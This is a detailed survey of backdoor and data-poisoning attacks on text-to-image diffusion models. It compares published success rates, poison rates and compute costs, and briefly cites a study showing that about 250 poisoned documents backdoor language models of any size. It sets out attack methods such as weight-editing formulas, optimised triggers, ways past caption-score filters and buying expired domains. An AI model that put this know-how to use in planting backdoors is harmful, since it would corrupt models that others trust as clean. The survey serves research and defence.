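The trigger does almost nothing if the backdoor loss has too little weight. Without the utility loss, the encoder becomes useless for ordinary work. When Struppek and colleagues paired an encoder trained this way with CLIP's image encoder, the two correctly classified only 2% of a standard set of photos, down from 70%.

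Between these extremes, the conflict is surprisingly mild. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 brought triggered prompts much closer to the target, while ordinary prompts stayed where they were. The encoder apparently has room for many extra rules, since even 32 backdoors still worked in one encoder, though less precisely. Oddly, at a weight of 10, even the triggered prompts ended up further from the target. Results at that weight varied a lot between training runs, so the training had probably become unstable.

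An average similarity of 0.98 can still hide damage, because the utility loss covers a broad sample of prompts and few of them are closely related to the target. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) therefore measures drift in meaning separately for prompts related to the target, such as requests for black and white pictures, and for unrelated prompts.

The attack can also fail in more visible ways. Traces of the original prompt sometimes remain in the picture, particularly when the trigger is in an extra keyword. The attack may fail to add attributes to subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities.

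Struppek and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has several. If an attacker alters only one, the others still produce clean encodings, which could weaken the backdoor. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines how an attack's success varies across these encoders.

The same training can make a model safer. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and empty text as the target, so that the encoder ignored those words. Other phrases, such as "taking a shower", could still lead to nude pictures.

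### Misusing personalisation

Personalisation lets people teach a model to depict their own things. The owner of a chow chow might supply a few photos captioned "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up name, and then ask for pictures of "[V] dog" in the snow. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used the same method to teach a model to associate photos of a chow chow with "beautiful car", so that a request for a beautiful car produced the dog.

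The target here is one particular dog, whereas BadT2I's object backdoor swaps in dogs or cats in general. Huang and colleagues consider a specific target more dangerous, because a picture of a specific president can do more harm than a picture of an arbitrary person.

The two personalisation methods tested gave very different results. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns a vector for it, without changing the denoising network. The entry can be a phrase such as "beautiful car", and the words "beautiful" and "car" still keep their own vectors. A prompt without the new entry doesn't use the new vector, so ordinary pictures barely change.

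DreamBooth keeps the existing vocabulary and its vectors, and retrains the denoising network to produce the new object from them. This is reasonable when "[V] dog" means a particular dog, because the network only has to learn what sets that dog apart from others. For a backdoor, "[V] car" has to mean a dog while "car" still means a car. These requirements conflict during training, and the resulting network sometimes produces the dog and sometimes a car.

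With Textual Inversion, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 99.3%. With DreamBooth, the rate depended on how triggers and targets were paired. The trigger "[V] fridge" produced the target clock 98% of the time. With "[V] car" as the trigger, the rate was 74% for the clock and 44% for a bowl of berries. DreamBooth also made the model much worse at ordinary requests. When asked for a backpack, the backdoored models produced a recognisable one 9% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the clean model. For dogs, the rate fell from 100% to 43%.

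Huang and colleagues compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. They probably didn't run BadT2I themselves but took the figure from Zhai and colleagues, since it is exactly the average of the two object-swap rates published there (65.8% and 73.0%). If so, the two figures come from different targets, prompts and classifiers, and the gap between them is little evidence that one attack works better than the other.

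### Calculating the new weights

Researchers developed model editing to correct or update models without retraining them. One method, TIME, changes how a model depicts a concept by default by rewriting the key and value matrices in cross-attention. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of calculation to plant a backdoor.

Take one of these matrices, $W$. It turns the encoding of the target, $c_{\text{target}}$, into a key or a value, $Wc_{\text{target}}$. The attacker looks for a new matrix $W^*$ that turns the encoding of the trigger into the same key or value, while staying as close as possible to the old matrix:

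$$W^* = \arg\min_{W'}\ \lVert W'c_{\text{trigger}} - Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the calculation penalizes changes to the matrix. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points. Both terms are squares of quantities that depend linearly on $W'$, so the sum has a single lowest point when $\lambda$ is above zero. Setting the slope to zero at that point gives a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. Training a whole network has no such exact solution, because the weights affect the loss through many nonlinear layers, so the program has to reduce the loss in small steps.

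When the trigger has a single vector, the solution is simple enough to interpret. For any word with vector $x$, the new matrix gives

$$W^*x = Wx + \frac{c_{\text{trigger}}\cdot x}{\lVert c_{\text{trigger}}\rVert^2+\lambda}\; W\left(c_{\text{target}} - c_{\text{trigger}}\right)$$

The last factor is the full shift from the trigger's old key or value to the target's. The fraction in front of it determines how much of that shift a word receives. If the trigger's vector has a squared length of 9 and $\lambda$ is 1, the trigger receives 9/10 of the shift. A word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's receives none, so its meaning doesn't change.

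This formula uses no training data. The text encoder supplies the two vectors, and the old matrix supplies the correct output for the target. In a training attack, the attacker can specify the goal only through examples, but here the attacker writes it directly into the equation.

Words that resemble the trigger also receive part of the shift, which causes problems when the trigger is a phrase. Wang and colleagues mostly used "beautiful cat" as the trigger, and added terms to the equation to keep the outputs for "beautiful" and "cat" from changing. If the vectors for "cat" and "beautiful cat" are nearly parallel, the matrix must change a lot to give them very different outputs. This may be why the model stopped working normally when they made $\lambda$ very small, since $\lambda$ limits those changes.

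CLIP's vector for a word depends on the words before it, so an edit calculated from "beautiful cat" alone will fit the phrase less exactly in the middle of a long sentence. Wang and colleagues show pictures in which the trigger works in various positions, but they measured the success rate only on prompts consisting of "a photo of a" followed by the trigger. With a zebra as the target, the rate was 100%, and the FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29.

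The method can also take a picture as its target. Wang and colleagues used Textual Inversion to find a vector that makes the model reproduce the picture, then put that vector into the same equation. They also planted five backdoors in one model with a 99.5% success rate, but as they added more, the model's ordinary pictures differed more from the clean model's.

### What later edits changed

EvilEdit redirects one word but not the ideas related to it, so a prompt for a man feeding a cat can produce a muddled picture with a zebra. In REDEditing, Guo and colleagues tried to redirect the related ideas as well. They asked DeepSeek, a language model, for matching pairs of facts (cats eat fish, zebras eat grass), kept the pairs most relevant to the picture, and solved for all of them in one calculation. They also held the target's own keys and values fixed and pushed the trigger's new ones away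 from its old ones.

Guo and colleagues tested these changes one after another, starting from EvilEdit's 82.0% success rate and FID of 45.48. Moving the related ideas raised the success rate to 86.6% and lowered the FID to 33.29. The other changes raised the success rate to 91.3% and lowered the FID to 25.34. The "11%" improvement in their abstract is therefore a relative gain, equal to 9.3 percentage points. The clean model's FID was 19.47, so ordinary pictures still got noticeably worse, despite the paper's claim of a change under 1.3%.

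They also tested the matrices separately. The success rate was 78.4% when they edited only the keys and 85.9% when they edited only the values. The higher rate for values makes sense because they carry what a word contributes to the picture, while the keys only determine where it goes. Editing a single layer gave a success rate of at most 32.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that the other layers still supply the cat, and the mixture makes no visual sense.

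In January 2026, *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* introduced two more attacks. One of them, AttnBackdoor, combines personalisation with EvilEdit's choice of weights. It trains only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, using a few photos of the target, so that the backdoor reproduces one particular object in detail. The researchers mixed in ordinary pictures to keep the trigger's other words from activating the backdoor.

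SemBackdoor edits the text encoder and uses no images. Each layer of the encoder contains a matrix that works rather like a look-up table, in which a key retrieves a value. SemBackdoor changes one of these matrices so that the trigger's key retrieves the target's value. Like EvilEdit, it calculates the change directly, but it first needs statistics showing which directions ordinary text uses most, so that it can steer the change away from them. Edits to the early layers succeeded about 98% of the time, while edits to the last few worked much less well. The researchers think this is because every later layer builds on the early ones.

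The reported success rates are 97.2% for AttnBackdoor and 98.6% for SemBackdoor, with FIDs of 38.48 and 28.64. In tests of different trigger types, from an everyday phrase to a misspelled word, the success rates were lower, ranging from 84% to 90% for AttnBackdoor and from 84.5% to 96.2% for SemBackdoor.

The paper also overstates how new the idea was. The researchers write that nobody had systematically examined whether model editing could serve an attacker, but EvilEdit had done this in 2024. They don't include it in their comparison. An attack called TWIST had also edited the text encoder's weights directly in 2025, as *Tuning Just Enough* notes. The researchers are more careful about how widely the attacks apply. They tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and they point out that some newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers to edit.

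### Tampering with what a generator looks up

Some generators use a retriever to find pictures in a database that match the prompt, then use those pictures as guidance, which allows the generator itself to be smaller. In *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026) attacked the retriever. They added a small share of target pictures to the database and trained the retriever to choose them whenever the trigger appears, so that the generator uses them as guidance instead of pictures that match the prompt.

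An altered text encoder can do something similar in ordinary image search. Struppek and colleagues put their encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search system without any further changes, and the trigger characters brought up images close to the targets. The attack by Fang and colleagues does require images, but the attacker adds them to the database rather than a training set, and so needs access to both the database and the retriever.

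### Why the published success rates disagree

The original papers report success rates of 100% for EvilEdit and 99.3% for the Textual Inversion attack, but other researchers measured lower rates for both. The table compares three sets of tests, with all figures in percentages. Wang and colleagues used a single prompt form, Guo and colleagues used varied prompts, and the benchmark figures come from *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

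| Attack | Single prompt form | Varied prompts | Benchmark: image classifier | Benchmark: GPT-4o | Benchmark: rest of the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 98.4 | 80.4 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 5.5 |
| BadT2I (object swap) | 47.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 |
| Personalisation, Textual Inversion | – | – | 76.3 | 88.7 | 30.3 |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth | 69.8 | 61.1* | 43.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 |
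| EvilEdit | 100 | 82.0 | 37.1 | 61.1 | 85.3 |
| REDEditing | – | 91.3 | – | – | – |

*Guo and colleagues do not name the personalisation method they tested.

The text-encoder attack and EvilEdit both score 18 points lower in the tests by Guo and colleagues than in those by Wang and colleagues. Varied prompts are the obvious explanation, especially for EvilEdit, which fits its edit to a phrase in isolation, but the trigger and model also differed. Guo and colleagues used "cat" on Stable Diffusion 2.1, while Wang and colleagues used "beautiful cat" on version 1.5. Each group also included its own attack, which scored highest in that group's comparison.

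Lin and colleagues compared five attacks on this task and had less reason to favor any of them, since none was their own. They used each one to plant the same backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which made it draw cats in place of dogs. They argue that earlier tests ignored everything in the picture except the target, so they added a measure of how well the picture matches the rest of the prompt. GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about pictures, wrote yes-or-no questions about the prompt's other details and used them to check the picture. The score is the share of those details that it found.

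The ranking is almost reversed on this measure. The text-encoder attack nearly always produced a cat, but it kept only 5.5% of the rest of the prompt because this version of the attack is designed to replace the encoding of the whole prompt. EvilEdit kept 85.3%, the most of any attack, but GPT-4o detected the cat in only 61.1% of its pictures.

The image classifier's 37.1% for EvilEdit is probably too low. The classifier gives each picture one label, so a picture of a cat on a sofa may count as a sofa. On ordinary requests for dogs, it recognised a dog in only about half of the pictures from any of the five models, including models where GPT-4o found most of the requested details. The test therefore favours attacks that replace the whole scene with a lone cat, which can score nearly 100%, over attacks that keep the scene, which can't score much above half. GPT-4o's figures are fairer to EvilEdit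 but still far below the 100% that Wang and colleagues reported.

The FIDs differ even more between papers. EvilEdit's is 16.29 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, 17.67 in the benchmark and 45.48 in the tests by Guo and colleagues. The text-encoder attack shows the same pattern, with 17.11, 19.25 and 30.11. Different comparison images are unlikely to explain Guo and colleagues' high scores, because they would also have raised the clean model's score, which was only 19.47. Oddly, Guo and colleagues also found a much worse FID when they edited only the keys (62.12) or only the values (49.54) than when they edited both (25.34), although editing both changes the model more. The benchmark suggests that EvilEdit does little harm to ordinary pictures, so REDEditing's large advantage here looks doubtful.

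Huang and colleagues found that Textual Inversion makes a better backdoor than DreamBooth, and the benchmark results support this. The FID was 18.44 for Textual Inversion and 38.25 for DreamBooth, the worst of the five.

Lin and colleagues also retested attacks that use altered pictures. Pan and colleagues had used plain data poisoning to get their pattern into about 73% of pictures, with prompts like "A photo of a garbage truck". With more complex prompts, Lin and colleagues found the pattern in 34.1%, and the FID was 105.20. BadT2I's pixel backdoor reached 99.6% in the same comparison. For turning pictures black and white, BadT2I reached 91.3% and the text-encoder attack 96.3%, and both kept most of the scene (90.7% and 65.9%). Lin and colleagues suggest that a target is harder to plant when it conflicts with the rest of the prompt, as when a cat replaces a dog.

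The benchmark tests only one object swap on one fairly old model. It also leaves out REDEditing, AttnBackdoor and SemBackdoor, whose success rates so far come only from their inventors.

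## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Papers on backdoors often give a single number for the data an attack needs, but they don't all count the same thing. Some count every training example the attacker uses, including the unaltered ones. Others count only the altered examples, or give the poison rate, which is the altered share of the total. In BadT2I, for example, Zhai and colleagues used 500 captioned pictures to train a model to draw cats instead of dogs. They altered 250 of the captions and none of the pictures, so a paper could report the attack as needing 500 examples, 250 examples or a poison rate of 50%.

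The table gives all three figures for five attacks. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photos, and CelebA-HQ has 30,000 larger photos of celebrities. The figures for personalisation and EvilEdit come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues.

| Attack | Examples used | Examples altered | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 2,500 | 5% |
| BadDiffusion on CelebA-HQ | 30,000 images | 6,000 | 20% |
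| Text encoder, one backdoor | 16,000 captions | 3,200 | 20% |
| BadT2I, object swap | 500 captioned images | 250 captions | 50% |
| Personalisation | 6 images | 6 (wrongly named) | 100% |
| EvilEdit | 0 | 0 | – |

The attacks with the highest poison rates use the fewest examples. A rate of 5% here means 2,500 altered images, while a rate of 100% means six photos with the wrong name. It is hard to judge an attack's difficulty without knowing both the poison rate and the number of poisoned examples.

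An attack can take less work than the number of altered examples suggests. BadDiffusion's 2,500 altered images all have the same target, such as a picture of a shoe, and a program stamps the same trigger on each one, so the attacker has to find only one target picture.

An attacker can also make up for a small collection by repeating it. BadT2I's object swap trained the model on each of its 500 pairs at least 250 times. This requires control of the training, because someone who only posts 500 pictures on the web can't decide how often they are repeated.

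A high poison rate doesn't necessarily make a model worse at producing ordinary pictures. Chou and colleagues concluded that a rate of 5% was enough for most of their triggers and targets on CIFAR-10. With a grey box as the trigger, though, the quality of ordinary pictures held steady up to a rate of about 30%, and with a stop sign it improved as the rate rose. On CelebA-HQ, a model trained with half its examples poisoned had an FID about 10% better than the original model's. A hired trainer who wants to plant a backdoor therefore has little reason to keep the poison rate low, unless the customer asks to see the training data.

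EvilEdit's zero needs a qualification, because the attack relies on data that somebody else has already paid for. It can turn a cat into a zebra only because the model learned from its original training pictures what zebras look like. The text-encoder attack has the same dependence. Struppek and colleagues point out that if a developer has filtered a concept out of the training data so thoroughly that the model can't draw it, a backdoor aimed at that concept will fail. (They add that filtering a large collection without human supervision is hard.)

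When the target is a particular picture that the model doesn't know, the attacker has to supply it. Wang and colleagues also list zero samples for the version of EvilEdit that learns its target from a picture. The number should be at least one by the standard they apply to personalisation.

### The attack with 635,561 captions

The largest number in that comparison is for the text-encoder attack, which made a Cyrillic "o" produce pictures of Rick Astley. Wang and colleagues list it as using 635,561 samples, a thousand times more than any other attack in their table. They say in the text that these samples are captions from the LAION-Aesthetics collection, but the table puts the number in the same column as BadT2I's 500 and personalisation's 6, so a reader could easily mistake the captions for poisoned pictures.

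The original paper doesn't give the figure of 635,561 captions. For a single backdoor, Struppek and colleagues report 12,800 ordinary captions and 3,200 altered ones, which is at most 16,000 in total, or 2.5% of that figure. The larger figure is probably the size of the whole collection from which the program drew its captions. Wang and colleagues ran the attack themselves in 64 seconds, possibly with different settings. At the speed that Struppek and colleagues report on an older graphics card, 635,561 captions would have taken nearly an hour.

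These captions also contain nothing harmful. The 12,800 are ordinary text, and so are the 3,200, except that a program has replaced every "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The attacker's intention is in the target prompt, a single short phrase. The number of altered captions grows in proportion to the number of backdoors, so an encoder with 32 backdoors might take about 100,000. The program generates these captions as it runs, so nobody has to write or collect them.

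The attack can use captions from any English text. When Struppek and colleagues switched to captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos, the similarity between triggered prompts and the target stayed at 0.89. The FID was 17.54 with the original collection and 17.68 with MS-COCO. Using more than 3,200 altered captions brought no improvement.

Struppek and colleagues retrained only the text encoder and used no pictures, but descriptions of their attack have become less accurate over time. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks*, published in January 2026, wrongly describes it as needing "end-to-end fine-tuning of the entire system" and a large number of poisoned samples. It also mentions "complex cross-modal alignment training", meaning training that matches text with pictures, which is impossible without pictures.

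Guo and colleagues' phrase "meticulously toxic data" also describes this attack poorly. Attackers who could retrain or edit a model and then publish it needed little poisoned data in 2022 and none by 2024.

### Can a better trigger reduce the poison rate?

Backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise have needed more poisoned data than this, and Truong and Le (2026) tried to reduce the amount in *TooBad*. They noticed that some triggers work much better than others under identical training. For example, an image of glasses might plant a backdoor more effectively than a stop sign. Their explanation is that an unusual pattern in the noise already pushes a clean model's pictures in some direction, which may happen to be closer to the target.

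So they replaced luck with a calculation. They look for the trigger $\delta$ that minimises

$$L(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert a(t)\,y+b(t)\,\epsilon-M(\epsilon+\delta,\,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The first two terms are the target picture $y$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$ in the proportions for step $t$. The last term, $M(\epsilon+\delta, t)$, is the half-finished picture that the clean model has reached at that step after starting from noise containing the trigger $\delta$. The calculation adjusts the trigger, without changing the model's weights, to make the noisy target and the half-finished picture as close as possible on average over steps and noise.

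The resulting trigger moves the clean model's pictures some way towards the target before any poisoning, so training has less to change and needs fewer altered examples. Truong and Le also limit the trigger's strength and the number of pixels it can change, so that it is hard to notice.

TooBad was compared on CIFAR-10 with VillanDiffusion, whose trigger was a stop sign, and UIBDiffusion, whose faint trigger is computed using an image classifier. All three attacks had a hat as the target, and the success rates are percentages.

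| Poison rate | Altered images | TooBad | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 94 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 98 | 38 | 16 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99 | 96 | 74 |

With 100 altered images, TooBad succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while the older attacks had no effect. The trigger is the most likely reason, because all three attacks use essentially the same training method. TooBad and UIBDiffusion both spread the trigger over the whole picture instead of stamping it on one patch, yet UIBDiffusion did worst, so spreading the trigger doesn't seem to be enough to explain TooBad's success. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, TooBad's success rate was similar whether the target was a cat (66%) or a stop sign (63%).

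The table also casts some doubt on the 5% that Chou and colleagues found sufficient for BadDiffusion. At that rate, their later attack, VillanDiffusion, succeeded only 38% of the time. The disagreement may be partly due to how success was measured. Chou and colleagues used the average pixel error between the output and the target, whereas Truong and Le counted how many pictures came close to the target. They found that models with a failed backdoor often produced black pictures with random marks, which had a misleadingly low pixel error. The 5% is best read as a rough figure that depends on the trigger, the target and how strict the test is.

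TooBad needs a lot of poisoned data on score-based models, where it reached a success rate of 69% at a poison rate of 25% and 98% at a poison rate of 50%. That is still better than the older attacks, which had no effect at poison rates below 50%.

It's less clear who benefits from needing less poisoned data. Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the training data. In their own scenario, however, the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. He controls all of the data, so he could poison 10% of it, or half. A low poisoning rate could help an employee hiding the attack from a colleague, or a company that fine-tunes models for customers who inspect the data. It doesn't help someone who can only post pictures on the web, because the trigger is in the starting noise.

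### Ten pictures and a natural phrase

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report success rates above 90% with only ten altered examples. Their trigger is an ordinary word in an ordinary phrase, such as "hand" in "a banana and a hand". The target can be any picture, and the experiments used targets such as a chessboard and a plain yellow square.

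A model trained on many pictures of hands strongly associates the word with them, so teaching it to connect the word with a chessboard would normally take a lot of training. Dai and colleagues reduce the training needed by changing the target picture. They adjust its pixels until CLIP scores it as a good match for the phrase, keeping the changes small enough that the picture looks almost the same to a person. They can make several versions of the target, each with slightly different changes, and the attacker then fine-tunes the model on these pictures.

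The method worked on models of very different sizes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 0.86 billion weights by the paper's count, to FLUX.1, which has 12 billion. It is one of the few attacks so far tested on a fairly recent generator.

But the ten examples are only the altered ones. The attacker also trains on ordinary pictures, so that a prompt for a banana without the trigger still produces a banana. He doesn't need to collect these pictures, because the clean model can generate them from the same prompts without the trigger.

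Dai and colleagues also define success loosely. A picture counts if it is more similar to the target than to a normal picture for the prompt without the trigger, so a blurry chessboard with a bit of banana in it could pass. They use only ten generated pictures for each measurement, so an attack that works 70% of the time would score nine or ten out of ten in about one measurement in seven.

Dai and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for needing a poison rate of 5%, since developers train the best models on millions or billions of pictures. The criticism is fair for attacks that plant pictures on the web. But their own attacker, like the one in TooBad, downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it himself, so he doesn't have to get pictures into a collection of billions. Ten pictures that he can repeat as often as he likes in a small fine-tuning set are not comparable to ten pictures on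 the internet.

### Poisoning a collection from the web

The need for data limits an attacker who can only post captioned pictures and hope that a developer collects them. LAION-5B, a collection that developers have used to train image generators, contains 5.85 billion captioned pictures. A poison rate of 5% would require about 290 million poisoned pictures, which would take more than nine years to upload at one per second. Even TooBad's lowest rate, 0.2%, would require almost 12 million.

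This arithmetic holds only if the poison has to be a fixed share of the whole collection, which is probably not the case for a narrow attack on a text-to-image model, because most captions have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose a collection contains a billion pairs, and 10,000 of the captions mention a certain breed of dog. An attacker who adds 500 poisoned pairs about that breed has poisoned only 0.00005% of the collection, but about 5% of the pairs that mention the breed. If the trigger is a made-up word that nobody else uses, the model learns the word only from the attacker's pairs.

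A made-up trigger word needs less poisoned data because no clean training images are captioned with it, but it affects fewer users because nobody types it by accident. A common word such as "cat" would affect far more users, but the poisoned images would have to counteract millions of clean pictures of cats.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *Nightshade* to let artists discourage companies from training on their work without permission. It exploits the scarcity of training pictures for each concept. Nightshade changes a picture of a dog, for example, so that people still see a dog but the model's image encoder represents it as something close to a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for a dog. Fewer than 100 of them were enough to corrupt one prompt in SDXL, a larger successor to the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

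That is a tiny number compared with 290 million, but the two attacks have different effects. Nightshade spoils a word for everyone who uses it, so people will notice the damage as soon as they ask for a dog. The garbage trucks in Pan and colleagues' experiment were also easy to notice. In addition, the SDXL test took a finished model and trained it further on new data. If a model were trained from scratch on billions of pictures, the poisoned ones would be mixed with more correctly labelled pictures of dogs, which would weaken their effect.

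It therefore matters whether the number of poisoned samples an attack needs grows with the size of the collection. The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

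If image generators behave the same way, the 290 million is irrelevant and a few hundred pictures might be enough. This seems plausible for a rare trigger, because more clean data doesn't add competing examples of a word that nobody uses. It seems less plausible for a common word like "cat", since a collection twice the size has about twice as many correctly labeled pictures of cats. However, an image generator learns from noisy pictures rather than from the next word in a text, and we can't infer from a result about gibberish how many examples it takes to teach a model a particular picture.

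The attacker also has to get his examples into the collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Collections like LAION are lists of captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone can buy those domains and put different pictures there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million pairs.

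That is 40,000 pictures, 1/500 of the number needed for a 5% poison rate but 400 times the number Nightshade needed for one prompt. The buyer can't choose the captions, though, because they are already in the list, so he has to look for expired addresses whose captions suit his attack. This rules out a made-up trigger word. Developers can also block the attack by keeping a digital fingerprint of each picture and rejecting any picture that has changed.

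### Filtering out mismatched captions

Many poisoned pairs are easy to spot because the caption doesn't describe the picture. A person would notice at once that the "garbage trucks" in Pan and colleagues' training set were other objects. A developer can also filter out such pairs automatically by computing each pair's CLIP score and discarding those below a certain value. The LAION-5B team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28, though to remove junk rather than poison.

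Dai and colleagues measured how their pairs would score on such a test. Before they adjusted the target pictures, the pairs scored between 0.18 and 0.26, while ordinary pictures of the same subjects scored between 0.31 and 0.34. A filter like LAION's would probably have removed all the unadjusted pairs, although scores from different CLIP models aren't strictly comparable. After the adjustment, the pairs scored between 0.67 and 0.83.

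A plain yellow square thus scored as a far better match for "a banana and a hand" than a real picture of a banana did. It would pass any filter that only sets a minimum score. But no unpoisoned pair of picture and caption in the paper's table scored above 0.34, so a developer who also set a maximum could easily catch these pictures. An attacker who knew about the maximum could presumably stop adjusting the picture earlier, at a score of about 0.33, though the backdoor might then need more examples.

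Other poisoned pairs don't need such tricks. The patch in BadT2I's pixel backdoor covers only about a sixteenth of the picture, and the caption still describes the rest, so the score should hardly drop. Nightshade's pictures also have captions that look correct to a person. A paper at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, reports successful backdoors from poisoned pictures whose captions match them.

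An attacker can also get past the filter by buying an expired domain and swapping its pictures after the makers of the list have scored the originals. The new pictures get through however badly they fit their captions, unless the developer downloads everything and scores it again.

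## How much computing does an attack need?

Few attackers could afford to train a text-to-image model from scratch. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 lists 150,000 hours of training on A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. This training would take 17 years on a single A100 and cost $300,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

Attackers rarely have to train an image generator from scratch, because anyone can download a trained one for free. It can already draw almost anything, so the attacker only has to train it to respond to the trigger. As *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) points out, open models let people skip the expensive part of training, and an attacker can do the same and then pass off the altered model as clean.

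### Fine-tuning or training from nothing

Chou and colleagues compared the two routes for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10's tiny photos. They fine-tuned an already trained model from Google for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and trained another from random weights for 400. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, but the fine-tuned model consistently made better ordinary pictures. In some cases 10 epochs were enough, such as when the target was a hat and the poison rate was 20%.

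The comparison leaves out the computing that Google had already used to train its model. The fine-tuned model started from that training, so its better pictures aren't surprising. This hardly matters to an attacker, since Google paid for the training. The better pictures also help the attacker's model pass inspection. In the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe, the victim measures the FID of a downloaded model and accepts it if the score is at least as good as advertised.

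An attacker saves far more than eightfold on a large model. Zhai and colleagues planted the pixel backdoor, the quickest version of BadT2I, in under two hours on four A100s. That is at most 8 processor-hours, or about 1/19,000 of the 150,000 processor-hours listed on the model card.

### How long the main attacks take

Wang and colleagues timed four kinds of attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a single A800, a close relative of the A100.

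| Attack | Time | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 43,962 seconds (about 12 hours) | 860 million |
| Personalisation | 144 seconds | 860 million |
| Text encoder | 64 seconds | 123 million |
| EvilEdit | 1 second | 19 million |

Personalisation changes as many weights as BadT2I but takes 1/300 of the time, so the number of weights changed doesn't explain these times. Personalisation is faster because it trains briefly on six photos, whereas BadT2I trains for thousands of steps and also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison. The text-encoder attack is quick because it never runs the image part of the generator, which accounts for most of the computing in the other two attacks.

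EvilEdit doesn't run the image part either. Its hardest step is inverting a 768-by-768 matrix, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues write that the attack takes one second on a "consumer-grade GPU", although they ran all their experiments on the A800, which is not a consumer product. The claim is still plausible because the attack requires so little calculation. When the target is a particular picture, the attacker first has to train a vector for it, which took another 301 seconds.

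The twelve hours for BadT2I and the "under two hours" that Zhai and colleagues reported are times for different jobs. The two hours are for the pixel backdoor, which needs 2,000 training steps. Wang and colleagues spent twelve hours trying to turn a cat into a zebra, and Zhai and colleagues used 8,000 steps for object swaps like this. Wang and colleagues also had one processor instead of four. With four times the steps and a quarter of the hardware, the job could have taken up to 32 hours. The actual time could be shorter because two hours was only an upper limit and splitting a job between four processors wastes some of their time. If Wang and colleagues did run all 8,000 steps, the pixel backdoor would take about three hours on their machine.

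Guo and colleagues' REDEditing paper repeats Wang and colleagues' timings, converted from seconds to minutes. It lists 732.70 minutes for BadT2I, 2.40 for personalisation and 1.07 for the text-encoder attack. A new twelve-hour training run would not match the old one to the second, least of all on a different version of Stable Diffusion. Only the timings for the two editing attacks are new, at about 5 seconds for EvilEdit and 7 for REDEditing. The twelve hours for BadT2I, the only long time in the table, therefore comes from a single measurement by Wang and colleagues.

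An attacker who wants to avoid detection may need more computing time. The attack in *Trigger without Trace* (2025) is slower than earlier ones because its training loss has an extra term that makes the model's attention to the trigger less regular. The paper reports an average of 21.8 minutes per backdoor over ten runs, which is still not much of an obstacle.

### Training fewer weights

Memory, as well as time, limits an attack, because a training program won't run if it needs more memory than the graphics card has. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) reduced the memory needed by training only selected blocks of the denoising network and freezing the rest. They measured the computing resources needed for one pass through 20,000 training examples on an A40, another data-centre card.

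| Attack | Weights changed, of 1,066 million | Memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues say that BadBlocks needs 30% of the computing resources and 20% of the processor time of conventional attacks. The 30% matches the memory figures in the table, where BadBlocks uses 5.6 GB and BadT2I uses 18.5 GB. A gaming card with 12 GB therefore has enough memory for BadBlocks but not for BadT2I, and Wu and colleagues report running successful attacks on one, the RTX 3060.

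Most of the memory saving comes from storing less for each frozen weight. For every weight it trains, a standard optimiser stores the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages. At four bytes each, that makes 16 bytes per weight, or 13.7 GB for BadT2I's 859 million weights. A frozen weight needs only its own four bytes. Freezing all but 18 million of the weights should therefore save about 10 GB, and the measured saving was 12.9 GB. The extra saving probably comes from intermediate results that the program no longer has to keep.

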